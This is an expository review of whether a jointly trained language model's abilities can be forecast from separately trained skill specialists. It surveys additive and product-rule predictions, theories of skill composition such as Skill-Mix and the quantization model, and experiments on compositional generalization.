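# Can the capabilities of a fully trained model be predicted from separately trained skill subsets?

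## What is being predicted, and from what

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its abilities depend heavily on its training data. For example, training on code makes it better at programming, and training on worked mathematics makes it better at mathematics. Suppose a developer makes four copies of one starting model and trains the first only on mathematics, the second only on code, the third only on tool use, and the fourth on all three datasets. Tool use means sending commands to outside software, such as a calculator or a search engine, and working with the results. How well can the developer predict the fourth copy's abilities from tests of the other three?

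The three narrow models are specialists, and the last copy is the joint model. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a frontier model trained from scratch, so the evidence comes from partial tests, many of them on small models.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it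 were picking among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing unrelated models is risky. Specialists and a joint model trained from the same base model usually avoid this problem.

Mid-training comes next, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for a phase between pretraining and post-training in which developers mix specialized data, such as code or mathematics, into the general text. In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with 20% code had a loss of 1.888 on Python code after fine-tuning (a perplexity of about 6.6), compared with 2.174 (about 8.8) for a model trained only on general text before fine-tuning. When the mixture contained mathematics instead of code, the loss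 on Python was 2.175.

In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks.

A downstream score is the result on an actual task, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. A model's loss on mathematical text may fall without the model solving more problems, so predicting the joint model's loss is not enough to predict its downstream score.

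### What counts as a skill

The data does not determine how to divide a model's capabilities into skills, even though mathematics, code and tool use look like natural units. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts et al., 2023) defines a skill as a unit of behaviour with associated data, such that training on some of that data improves results on the rest. Writing questions in Spanish, Spanish as a whole, and writing questions in any language all fit this definition. In Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks, Spanish makes up 5% of the data and question writing 4%, while only 0.2% is both. A developer who divides the collection by language will therefore get different specialists from one who divides it by task.

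How the data is divided into skills affects how independent the skills appear. Chen and colleagues drew an arrow from one skill to another if training on both taught the second skill with no more total data than training on the second alone. When they divided Alpaca, a set of instruction-following examples, by type of instruction, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present. Dividing a legal corpus by source gave 3.9%, and dividing Natural Instructions by task category gave 42.7%. Because the datasets also differ, these figures do not isolate the effect of the grouping. A random division produces every possible arrow, because each part resembles all the others. Specialists trained on random parts would probably predict the joint model well, but the developer would learn almost nothing about skills from them.

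Real specialists also change in areas outside their own. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety from one seven-billion-parameter model, a setup close to the running example. The starting model scored 11.8 on code and 25.3 on tool use, while the mathematics specialist scored 22.1 and 19.8. A gain on one skill from training on another is called transfer, and a loss is called interference. Part of the mathematics specialist's gain on code may have little to do with mathematics, since every specialist also trained on general instruction data and even the safety specialist improved on code, to 15.7.

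### Three targets and three strengths of prediction

"What the joint model can do" covers three different targets:

- **Its score on each separate skill.** Does it solve mathematics problems as well as the mathematics specialist does?
- **Its score on tasks that combine skills.** A user might ask a statistical question that requires the model to fetch data with a tool, write a program to analyze the data, and check whether the answer makes mathematical sense. No specialist has trained on all the parts of such a task.
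- **Abilities that nobody trained for.** The joint model might turn out to be able to find security holes in software, although no part of its data taught that as a skill. If every specialist scores zero on a test of this ability, there is nothing to add up.

Success on one target does not guarantee success on the next. A joint model could match all three specialists on their own tests and still fail to combine their skills.

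Predictions also vary in strength. The weakest useful kind ranks candidate data mixtures without estimating how good the resulting models will be. *DataDecide* (2025) measures how often small training runs pick the dataset that turns out better for a model with a billion parameters. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that the ranking of mixtures stayed nearly unchanged between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Both papers predict large models from small ones rather than a whole from its parts, but the distinction between ranking mixtures and estimating performance applies to both kinds of prediction.

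Predicting the level means predicting the score itself. If a method forecasts 40, 45 and 50 for three mixtures whose true scores are 60, 65 and 70, it ranks them perfectly, but every forecast is twenty points too low. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing a recipe, but predicting whether the model will pass a threshold requires an accurate score.

Ruling out an ability in the joint model is even harder, because the developer needs an upper limit on what combining the skills could add, and an accurate average forecast does not provide one.

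### Adding up the gains

The simplest way to predict the joint model is to assume that gains add. Write S(0) for the base model's score on some test, S(A) and S(B) for the scores of specialists in skills A and B, and S(AB) for the score of a model trained on both. The additive prediction is the base score plus the two gains:

S(0) + [S(A) − S(0)] + [S(B) − S(0)] = S(A) + S(B) − S(0)

The interaction is the amount by which the true result differs from that prediction:

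I(A,B) = S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(0)

Suppose the base model scores 20 on a test of word problems, the mathematics specialist 45 and the code specialist 30. The gains are 25 and 10, so the additive prediction is 55. If the joint model scores 62, the interaction is 62 − 45 − 30 + 20 = 7, and the two skills have helped each other. If it scores 50, the interaction is −5. With tool use as a third skill, the gap between the additive prediction and the joint model's score is the sum of an interaction for each of the three pairs and a remainder that appears only when all three skills are present. Tests of single specialists cannot measure any of these four terms.

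Whether a result counts as synergy depends on the definition. *MTV* (2026), a study of image models trained on several objectives at once, compares the joint gain with the better of the two single gains instead of their sum. By that measure, the invented joint score of 50 shows 20% synergy, because the joint gain of 30 is 20% larger than the best single gain of 25, but the additive formula counts the same score as a shortfall. *MTV* found positive average synergy for all pairs of objectives, typically between 20% and 50%. When the two single gains are equal, though, even 50% synergy is less than addition would predict, because the joint gain is 1.5 times either single gain rather than twice. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) uses the word for data from one domain that lowers the loss on a benchmark faster than the baseline rate.

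The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base model solves 50% of problems and each of two specialists solves 80%. Adding the two 30-point gains predicts 110%, which is impossible. An alternative is to multiply the improvements in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The base model's odds are 1 to 1 and each specialist's are 4 to 1, a fourfold improvement, so the prediction is 16 to 1, or about 94%. A joint model that scored 94% would therefore have an interaction of −16 points on the percentage scale and roughly zero on the odds scale. Near the top of a test, a negative interaction may arise only because scores cannot exceed 100%.

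### Multiplying the steps

Addition is a poor fit for tasks that need several skills in sequence, because one failure can spoil the whole task. The usual starting point for these tasks is the product rule, which multiplies the probabilities of getting each step right, assuming the steps are independent. If a task has *k* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^*k*. For ten steps, that is about 0.35 when *p* is 0.90, 0.60 when *p* is 0.95, and 0.90 when *p* is 0.99.

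Small errors in the inputs therefore become large errors in the forecast. Near *p* = 0.95, an error of one percentage point in the step probability shifts the ten-step prediction by about six points. A developer who wants to predict levels on long tasks has to measure the component skills precisely.

The rule also assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states these assumptions and then tests how models behave in practice. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth turn the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual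 turns fell as the task went on, and fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this sensitivity to past mistakes. For the others, the product rule overestimated their success.

The rule can also be far too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on sequences of up to twenty subtasks on simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it met them singly, which implies about 35% success on twenty in a row, but it achieved 72.7%. Across all the models, on the sequences that at least one model could pass, the rule predicted 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. The paper gives two likely reasons. The grader checked the final result and only the earlier steps it depended on, so the models did not have to get all twenty right. Models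 that handled the early part of a simulated environment also tended to handle the rest, so their successes were correlated.

Failures also cluster. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The decisive error came a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that steps fail independently.

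In Sinha's and Wan's experiments, the same model performs both the single steps and the long task. Forecasting from specialists, as in the running example, also requires assuming that the joint model performs each step as reliably as the relevant specialist, which these experiments don't test.

### How many training runs prediction could save

With *n* skills there are *n* specialists, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2^*n* subsets, including the base model with no added skill.

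| Skills | Specialists | Pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

A developer could train every combination of three skills, but doing the same for ten would take 1,023 runs beyond the base model. Ten runs would be enough if the specialists alone could predict the rest, and 55 would be enough if pairwise interactions were also needed. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, make the same point about training data in general. They divided a collection of scientific papers and Wikipedia articles into 139 parts, and the number of possible subsets of 139 parts has 42 digits. Developers also have to choose the proportions of each source, which multiplies the options. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites the cost of finding good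 mixtures by trial and error as the motive for many methods that predict them from smaller experiments. Reliable prediction would also help developers anticipate a model's abilities before they release it.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A difference in how the developer trained the models can look like an interaction between skills. A fair comparison requires the same base model, model size and total compute, and the same data for each skill.

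Na and colleagues' design meets most of these conditions. They started all models of a given size from one seed model and trained each for one billion tokens on every part of the data it was given. A model trained on two parts thus received two billion tokens, the same total as the two separate models together. But the joint model also had twice as much further training as either specialist. Halving its training would remove that difference but would also halve the data it sees for each skill, so experimenters have to choose whether to match total training or data per skill, and report which they matched.

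The data condition is easy to break by accident. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which examines how bad training data in narrow domains shifts a model's behaviour, avoids this by keeping the total amount of bad data fixed and training each single-domain model on exactly the amount its domain had in the mixture. The researchers could not use the sum of the single-domain effects as their prediction, because the effect of a single domain levelled off so quickly that no one model could have reached that sum. Instead, they added together the weight changes from the separately trained models, without further training, and used the merged model as the baseline. Against this baseline, financial and sports data together had a larger effect than expected, while two pairs that included code showed no interaction.

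Using Morrison and colleagues' specialists to predict the jointly retrained model raises two further difficulties. First, the specialists are larger than that model, which is an ordinary network of seven billion parameters, because each has a second set of feed-forward layers alongside the original ones. Second, all the specialists were trained on the same general instruction data. If the base score S(0) comes from a model without that data, the additive formula counts the data's benefit once for every specialist. A better S(0) would come from a base model further trained on only the shared data.

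## What theory says about parts and wholes

The additive formula and the product rule do not explain where the scores they use come from. Several theories try to explain how training produces single skills and combinations of them. These theories describe one model trained on one body of data, so a developer needs further assumptions to forecast a joint model from specialists.

### From falling loss to combined skills

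In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) treat a training corpus as a collection of short texts. An unknown process creates each text by picking *k* skills at random from a long list and writing something that requires all of them. In one of their examples, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". Understanding this sentence requires resolving the pronoun "they", following a causal claim and knowing something about demonstrations.

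Arora and Goyal represent skills and texts as the two kinds of nodes in a bipartite graph, where a line joins each text to the *k* skills it requires. They imagine adding multiple-choice questions to each text to test the model's comprehension. The model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the texts joined to that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on the texts joined to both.

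The next step connects competence to the loss. For the Chinchilla family of language models, researchers fitted this scaling law, with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the excess loss, and increasing both *N* and *D* tenfold roughly halves them. Arora and Goyal assume that the model's average loss on the comprehension questions closely tracks this excess. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of log 2 on that question. All of that loss is excess, because any adult reader finds the question easy.

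If the average loss on the questions is δ, the model can make serious mistakes on at most a share θ = 2δ of the texts. Those mistakes might all fall on the same few skills, and the central theorem limits how far this can happen. Among *M* texts, there are about 2^(H(θ)M) ways to choose which share θ goes wrong, where H is the binary entropy function. Now take any group containing a fraction α of the skills. The probability that random lines give this group β times its expected share of the mistakes is about 2^(−kθKM), where

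K = βα log₂ β + (1 − βα) log₂[(1 − βα)/(1 − α)]

When kθK exceeds H(θ), such a concentration almost certainly does not occur anywhere in the graph. For example, if the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and each text requires eight skills, the condition guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of about 31% or less. With sixteen skills per text, the limit falls to about 24%.

Arora and Goyal extend the result to combinations of *t* skills by joining the texts at random into groups of *t*. A joined text counts as wrong if any of its parts is wrong, so the error rate is at most *t* times higher. A model large enough to divide the excess loss by *t* cancels this increase, so its guarantee for combinations of *t* skills is identical to the smaller model's guarantee for single skills. A tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, so it gives pairs of skills the guarantee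 that single skills had before, and a hundredfold increase does the same for sets of four.

However, the joined texts need not be related. This step therefore shows that a model can use several skills correctly side by side, which may be easier than combining them in one argument.

Most of these combinations cannot have been in the training data. Arora and Goyal suppose that there are 10,000 skills and that a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, with its size scaled up to match, should then handle most sets of eight. 10,000 skills form about 2.5 × 10^27 different sets of eight. Even if every token began a new text with a new set, the training data would include only one set in 250 trillion.

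### What the theory needs

The guarantee depends on random mixing. If mathematics and tool use never appear in the same text, a model could fail at every task that combines them without any effect on its loss, because the loss is averaged only over texts that exist. Real text does not mix skills randomly. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as newspapers, mathematics and code, with random mixing inside each. But their theory cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within each cluster, which a developer adding code to a training mixture would want to know.

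The theory also counts each mistake against every skill in the text. A model that applies four skills correctly and misuses a fifth is marked as failing on all five. This rule underestimates competence on single skills, but because of it, Arora and Goyal do not need to know which skill caused each mistake or define how skills work together to produce an answer.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers most combinations of skills but no particular one, and only on texts like those in the training data. Applying the theory requires the loss of a single model trained on mixed text. Knowing a mathematics specialist's loss on mathematical text and a code specialist's loss on code does not give a developer that figure. A developer who could forecast it in some other way could use the theory to estimate the mixed-text model's competence on combinations of skills.

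### Skill-Mix, a test of random combinations

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, built a test around this prediction in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They chose 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. Each prompt gives *k* random skills, with definitions and examples, and one random topic. The model must write a short text about the topic that uses all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. When the researchers tried the test themselves with *k* = 4, they needed more than seven minutes per question on average.

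An answer earns one point for each skill, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat each graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. Each model wrote three answers per prompt, the grader marked each answer three times, and the best answer counted. When five language researchers graded a small sample, their grades differed more from one another than their average did from GPT-4's grades. The Llama grader gave higher grades than GPT-4, especially to other Llama models.

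With GPT-4 as the grader, the models earned full marks on these shares of the prompts:

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42% | 22% | 9% | 8% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4, strictest version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

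The strictest version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the answer mentions by name.

GPT-4's results on pairs of skills would have poorly predicted its results on larger sets. If full marks on a set of *k* skills required *k* independent successes, 94% on pairs would imply about 97% per skill and 86% on sets of five, but the actual figure was 36%. The comparison is rough because the score also depends on whether the text fits the topic, makes sense and meets the length limit, and it takes the best of three attempts.

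The test only loosely supports the theory. Larger Llama-2 models did better than smaller ones with the same training data, as the theory would suggest. But writing a text is a different task from answering questions about one, and the scores do not show whether a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

Yu and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 was doing more than copying. Let p_s be the average frequency of a skill in the training text, p_t that of a topic, and *L* the number of sentences. If skills occur independently, the share of all combinations that appear in the corpus is at most

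p_s^k × p_t × L

The researchers used RedPajama, a public dataset, to estimate that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and *L* at most 50 billion. The limit is then about 7% for *k* = 5 and 0.1% for *k* = 6. Under the strictest version, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of prompts at *k* = 5 and 8% at *k* = 6, so more than a third of its successes must have used combinations that were not in the corpus. Its margin over the limit is small at *k* = 5 and large at *k* = 6. The argument is weaker because RedPajama stands in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data and because the researchers checked independence only for pairs. If certain rhetorical devices often occur together, the training text would contain more combinations than the formula allows.

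Later results are sparse. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) gave the test to DBRX, a model with 132 billion parameters, whose scores generally fell as *k* rose from one to four. Scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so the table is probably a poor guide to what current models can do. High scores would also be harder to interpret if developers had trained on similar examples. Preliminary results in the original paper suggested that such training raises scores, and *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) later studied the effect.

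### Skills as discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain differently how skills accumulate. They suppose that knowledge consists of indivisible units, or quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a sequence of numbers. In their account, models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequency with which the *n*th quantum is useful is proportional to n^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an excess loss proportional to n^−α. The model learns each quantum suddenly, but its average loss falls smoothly as it learns many of them.

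"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of very unequal frequency. For each subtask, a small network had to tell whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while its total loss followed a smooth power law.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. The theory can explain this if most predictions use many quanta, but a gradual process would explain it too. Michaud and colleagues also grouped tokens that seemed to rely on the same skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty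 at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

The theory implies that additive forecasts from specialists can be too low or too high. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn some unit, and the mathematics data and the code data each contain 600. Neither specialist learns the unit, but a joint model trained on both datasets sees 1,200 examples and does. Limited capacity can make the forecast too high. If a network has room for only a fixed number of units, the joint model has to cover both subjects and may leave out rare units that the specialists had room for.

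Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. For a joint model, that means counting useful examples across the whole mixture, which the specialists' test scores don't measure. Frequency may not be enough, though, because the quantization model treats quanta as independent, and some skills probably depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which the time needed to learn the *n*th skill can grow in proportion to *n*. The quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training, and the Domino model seems to fit published results better in this respect.

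### Composite abilities as products

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tracked when models learn to combine properties during training. The models were diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and they learned to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They were trained on some of the eight combinations and tested on the others. They first learned to draw the combinations that differed from the closest training example in one property, at around the 20th pass through the data. The ability to draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared suddenly at around the 40th. Color was the bottleneck, since the model had learned shape and size much earlier.

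A simple formula describes this pattern. If a model has probability *p* of learning each of *n* abilities at every time step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all of them by step *t* is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With *p* = 0.1, the probability for a single ability is 65% after 10 steps, 88% after 20 and 99% after 40. For a task that needs five abilities, the probabilities after the same numbers of steps are 12%, 52% and 93%. Steady progress on individual abilities can therefore look like a sudden jump on a task that combines them, which is relevant to the dispute over emergent abilities in larger models.

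However, the multiplicative relationship is partly built into the measurement. Okawa and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognize shape, color and size, and defined accuracy as the product of the probabilities the three assigned to the correct values. The experiment shows that progress on the properties is uneven and that the slowest one limits overall progress, but it isn't independent evidence that the success rates of component abilities multiply.

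Another of their experiments shows that learning the parts is not always enough. The training combinations included every shape, color and size but differed from each other in more than one property. The model linked properties incorrectly and drew triangles when asked for circles. Further training with a missing combination added did not fix the problem, and in some cases made the model forget what it had learned. A developer who multiplies the specialists' success rates assumes that the joint model keeps the parts separate, and testing each part alone cannot confirm this.

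### When the training data determines the whole

Formal results since 2024 give conditions under which a model can handle combinations it has not seen. The most basic condition is that the training data must determine the right answer. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) makes this condition exact for a simple class of networks that represent each object as a point and each relation as a step from one point to another. Suppose a *z* step always equals an *x* step followed by a *y* step. A network could fit many examples of all three and still have the wrong rule for *z* if the *z* examples involve different objects from the others. Rydel proves that the data determines such a rule if and only if the rule lies entirely within the directions that the training facts constrain.

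When Rydel added a single *z* example connecting the two ends of a known *x*-then-*y* path, networks with one, two and three layers got 77.4%, 100% and 100% of the untrained combinations right. Identical networks that continued training without this example got 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6%. This suggests that training a joint model on the specialists' pooled data may not help if nothing in the data links the skills, and that a small amount of linking data could change the result in a way nobody could have predicted by testing the specialists.

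Even when the data links the parts, one example may not be enough. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which the answer to one lookup feeds into a second. If two pairs of inputs repeatedly give the same final answers in the same contexts, a model can learn to treat the pairs as interchangeable. A dataset's coverage is the set of inputs that such substitutions can produce from its training examples. Accuracy on covered inputs rose with the number of contexts in which the model had seen two pairs give the same answers, while accuracy on all other inputs stayed at chance however long training lasted. As a result, accuracy was lower on rare combinations even when they were covered. Developers can calculate coverage from the data before training, at least for tasks this simple.

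*Learning by Analogy* (2025) proves a more general condition of this kind, assuming that a hierarchy of hidden variables generates the data. A model can generalize to a new combination if, for each hidden variable, some training combination covers the range of values that variable's direct causes can take. Different variables can rely on different training combinations. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) shows that results depend heavily on which new combinations are tested. Models that answered without intermediate steps were nearly perfect on some new sequences of operations and failed completely on others, depending largely on whether the new sequence was equivalent to one from training.

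Some learning methods cannot combine parts correctly, however good the data is. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyzed kernel models, a simplified mathematical approximation of neural networks. They assumed that inputs consist of separate components and that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. On a new pair of components, such a model can only add a value for the first to a value for the second. This works for adding two numbers, but the model cannot infer that A is equivalent to C from knowing that A is equivalent to B and B to C. With three or more components, the model can also use values for the partial combinations it saw in training, which is enough for some tasks where context determines which component matters. Even in this simple setting, adding across skills therefore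 gives a good forecast only for certain tasks.

### How many combinations a model must see

When tasks have a regular structure, a learner may need to train on only a small sample of the combinations. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered tasks with *T* steps and *D* possible operations at each step, which gives D^T tasks. They proved that a learner can succeed on any of these tasks, with at most a 2% chance of failure, after training on about D ln(100DT) of them. With ten operations and five steps, that is 86 tasks out of 100,000. The result holds if the training tasks are a uniform random sample with plenty of examples of each, the operations can be told apart from the data, and the learner sees a few demonstrations of the new task.

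A random sample of this size almost certainly includes every operation at every step, and an experiment suggests that success on new tasks depends on this coverage. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate whether three hidden positions in a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, and to write out its intermediate results. When they removed every training task that used positions 4 and 6 together, the model still got 96.2% right on those tasks. When they removed the tasks with position 5 in the second step, it got 45.6% right on those, about chance, even though it had seen position 5 in other steps. Without intermediate results, the transformer did little better than chance on new tasks, no matter how many tasks it trained on.

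Complex examples alone can also be a poor way to train a model. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of *k* lookups that alternate between rules given in the prompt and rules the model has to learn. It proves that the data or computation needed to learn from full-length chains alone grows exponentially with *k*. This result applies to a broad class of methods that serves as a model of gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Adding shorter chains reduces the growth to polynomial, whether training moves from short chains to long ones or mixes all lengths from the start.

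The successful training data in both cases includes chains of the full length, so the shorter chains do not replace the long ones. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) takes a similar approach in its theoretical analysis, combining examples of the basic skills with a few composite examples that show how to put them together. In experiments with reinforcement learning, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise found that models needed exposure to basic skills inside combinations before they could recombine them reliably. The training data of separately trained specialists contains the simple examples but not the composite ones, so these positive results do not carry over to a joint model trained only on their combined data.

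## Skills that cannot be learned in isolation

Any forecast from specialists assumes that each has learned its skill, but training only on data that requires a hard skill may not teach it. Wang and colleagues analyzed one example, chains of lookups. A transformer with five layers can represent a chain of 16 lookups exactly, so learning from long chains alone is exponentially hard because of the training data, not the size of the network. A specialist trained only on long chains would fail where a joint model also trained on short ones could succeed.

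### A task that no narrow network learned

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found an extreme case in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They extended the quantization paper's problem of telling whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit was assigned its own set of four task bits. When one control bit was on, the network had to solve the problem for that bit's set, which was an atomic task. When all four were on, it had to solve the problem for all 16 assigned bits together, which was the composite task.

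The researchers trained 40 small networks on equal parts of the four atomic tasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Only a fifth of the mixed data was composite, so the successful networks had typically seen far fewer composite examples than the networks trained on the composite task alone.

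On this kind of problem, a network that tracks 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than chance, so partial progress gives training almost no signal. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. With the mixed data, a network can learn the four small problems first and then combine their answers, which is another four-bit problem. The atomic examples act as a curriculum even though the data is unordered.

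The effect of depth partly supports this explanation. If one layer solves the small problems and the next combines the answers, networks with a single hidden layer should struggle with the composite task. They learned it in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly than networks with two hidden layers. But they did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so broad data must also help in some other way.

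A developer who tested only the composite specialist would see a network stuck at chance and might conclude that the model could not learn the skill. If the atomic specialists also scored at chance on the composite task, the additive formula would predict chance performance for the joint model, and all of the joint model's success would count as interaction. Although a specialist's success shows that its data can teach the skill, its failure may show only that the data lacks something simpler, which weakens any safety claim based on that failure.

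It is unclear how often this happens. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. Partial knowledge also helps on most real tasks, so a narrow model can improve gradually.

To study where skills are located inside a trained network, they also trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then tried to remove one family by deleting the neurons that the other needed least. After a little more training, some of the unwanted skill often came back, although this varied greatly between runs. Similarly, when they narrowed a Llama language model to Python code, deleting random components worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the components that seemed least relevant to Python. Developers can therefore separate two skills more cleanly in the training data than in the trained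 network.

### Measuring which skills help which

Chen and colleagues build a skill graph by training one copy of the base model on each skill and one on each pair of skills, all for the same number of steps. They draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if training on both lowers the loss on B more than training on B alone.

This test is demanding because the examples of A replace about half the examples of B and have to be more useful than the ones they replace. A missing arrow therefore does not show that A is useless to B. In the additive formula, by contrast, the joint model is trained on all the data for both skills.

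Training on every pair of skills takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues also use a shortcut: they train briefly on A alone and draw an arrow from A to B if the loss on B falls. They used this shortcut to build the graphs for Alpaca, the legal corpus and Natural Instructions, which differ greatly in density. Those densities therefore reflect transfer from one skill to another, rather than the benefit of training on both.

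The full method gave a surprising result on LEGO, a set of artificial puzzles. Each puzzle defines a chain of variables in scrambled order, such as a = 1, b = not a, c = b and d = not c, and asks for the value of one of them. Skill 1 is finding the first variable in the chain, skill 2 the second, and so on. Training on skills 2 and 4 together gave a lower loss on skill 4 than training on skill 4 alone, but training on skills 3 and 4 together gave about the same loss. A person would expect skill 4 to depend most directly on skill 3, since the third variable defines the fourth.

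Other results also contradict the obvious graph. In a branching version of the puzzle, two variables depended on the same parent but not on each other, yet training on both skills helped with each. In three-digit addition, a model learned to predict the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when half the examples asked for the tens digit instead, even though the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens digit.

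A person bases a hand-drawn skill graph on the information that each answer requires. The measured graph shows whether examples of one skill speed up learning of another, for a particular model and amount of training. Chen and colleagues do not explain why skill 2 helped with skill 4 when skill 3 did not. Skill 3 may be almost as hard as skill 4, so its examples are not an easier starting point. Two skills may also help each other because they rely on a similar computation, even if neither is part of the other.

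Whether adding a second skill helps or hinders learning can depend on how training is measured. In the branching puzzle, a model trained only on skill 4 reached the target loss in 2,100 steps, while a model trained on skills 2 and 4 needed 2,700. Adding skill 2 therefore increased the total training needed. But only about half of the second model's examples involved skill 4, equivalent to about 1,350 steps, so it needed less data on that skill.

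Chen and colleagues also found benefits from related skills in Natural Instructions, using a pretrained model with 125 million parameters. They trained one copy on writing questions in Spanish and another on equal parts of that task, writing questions in English, and answering questions in each language. The second copy had a 4.1% lower loss on writing Spanish questions, despite seeing only a quarter as many examples of that task. Adding text-matching examples lowered the loss on stance detection (judging whether a text supports or opposes a claim) by 11%. Their Skill-it algorithm, which adjusts the mixture during training, increased these reductions to 5.3% and 13.6%. The models trained on a single skill still learned it, but less efficiently than models trained on broader data. Chen and colleagues trained the models for only 600 steps and measured only loss.

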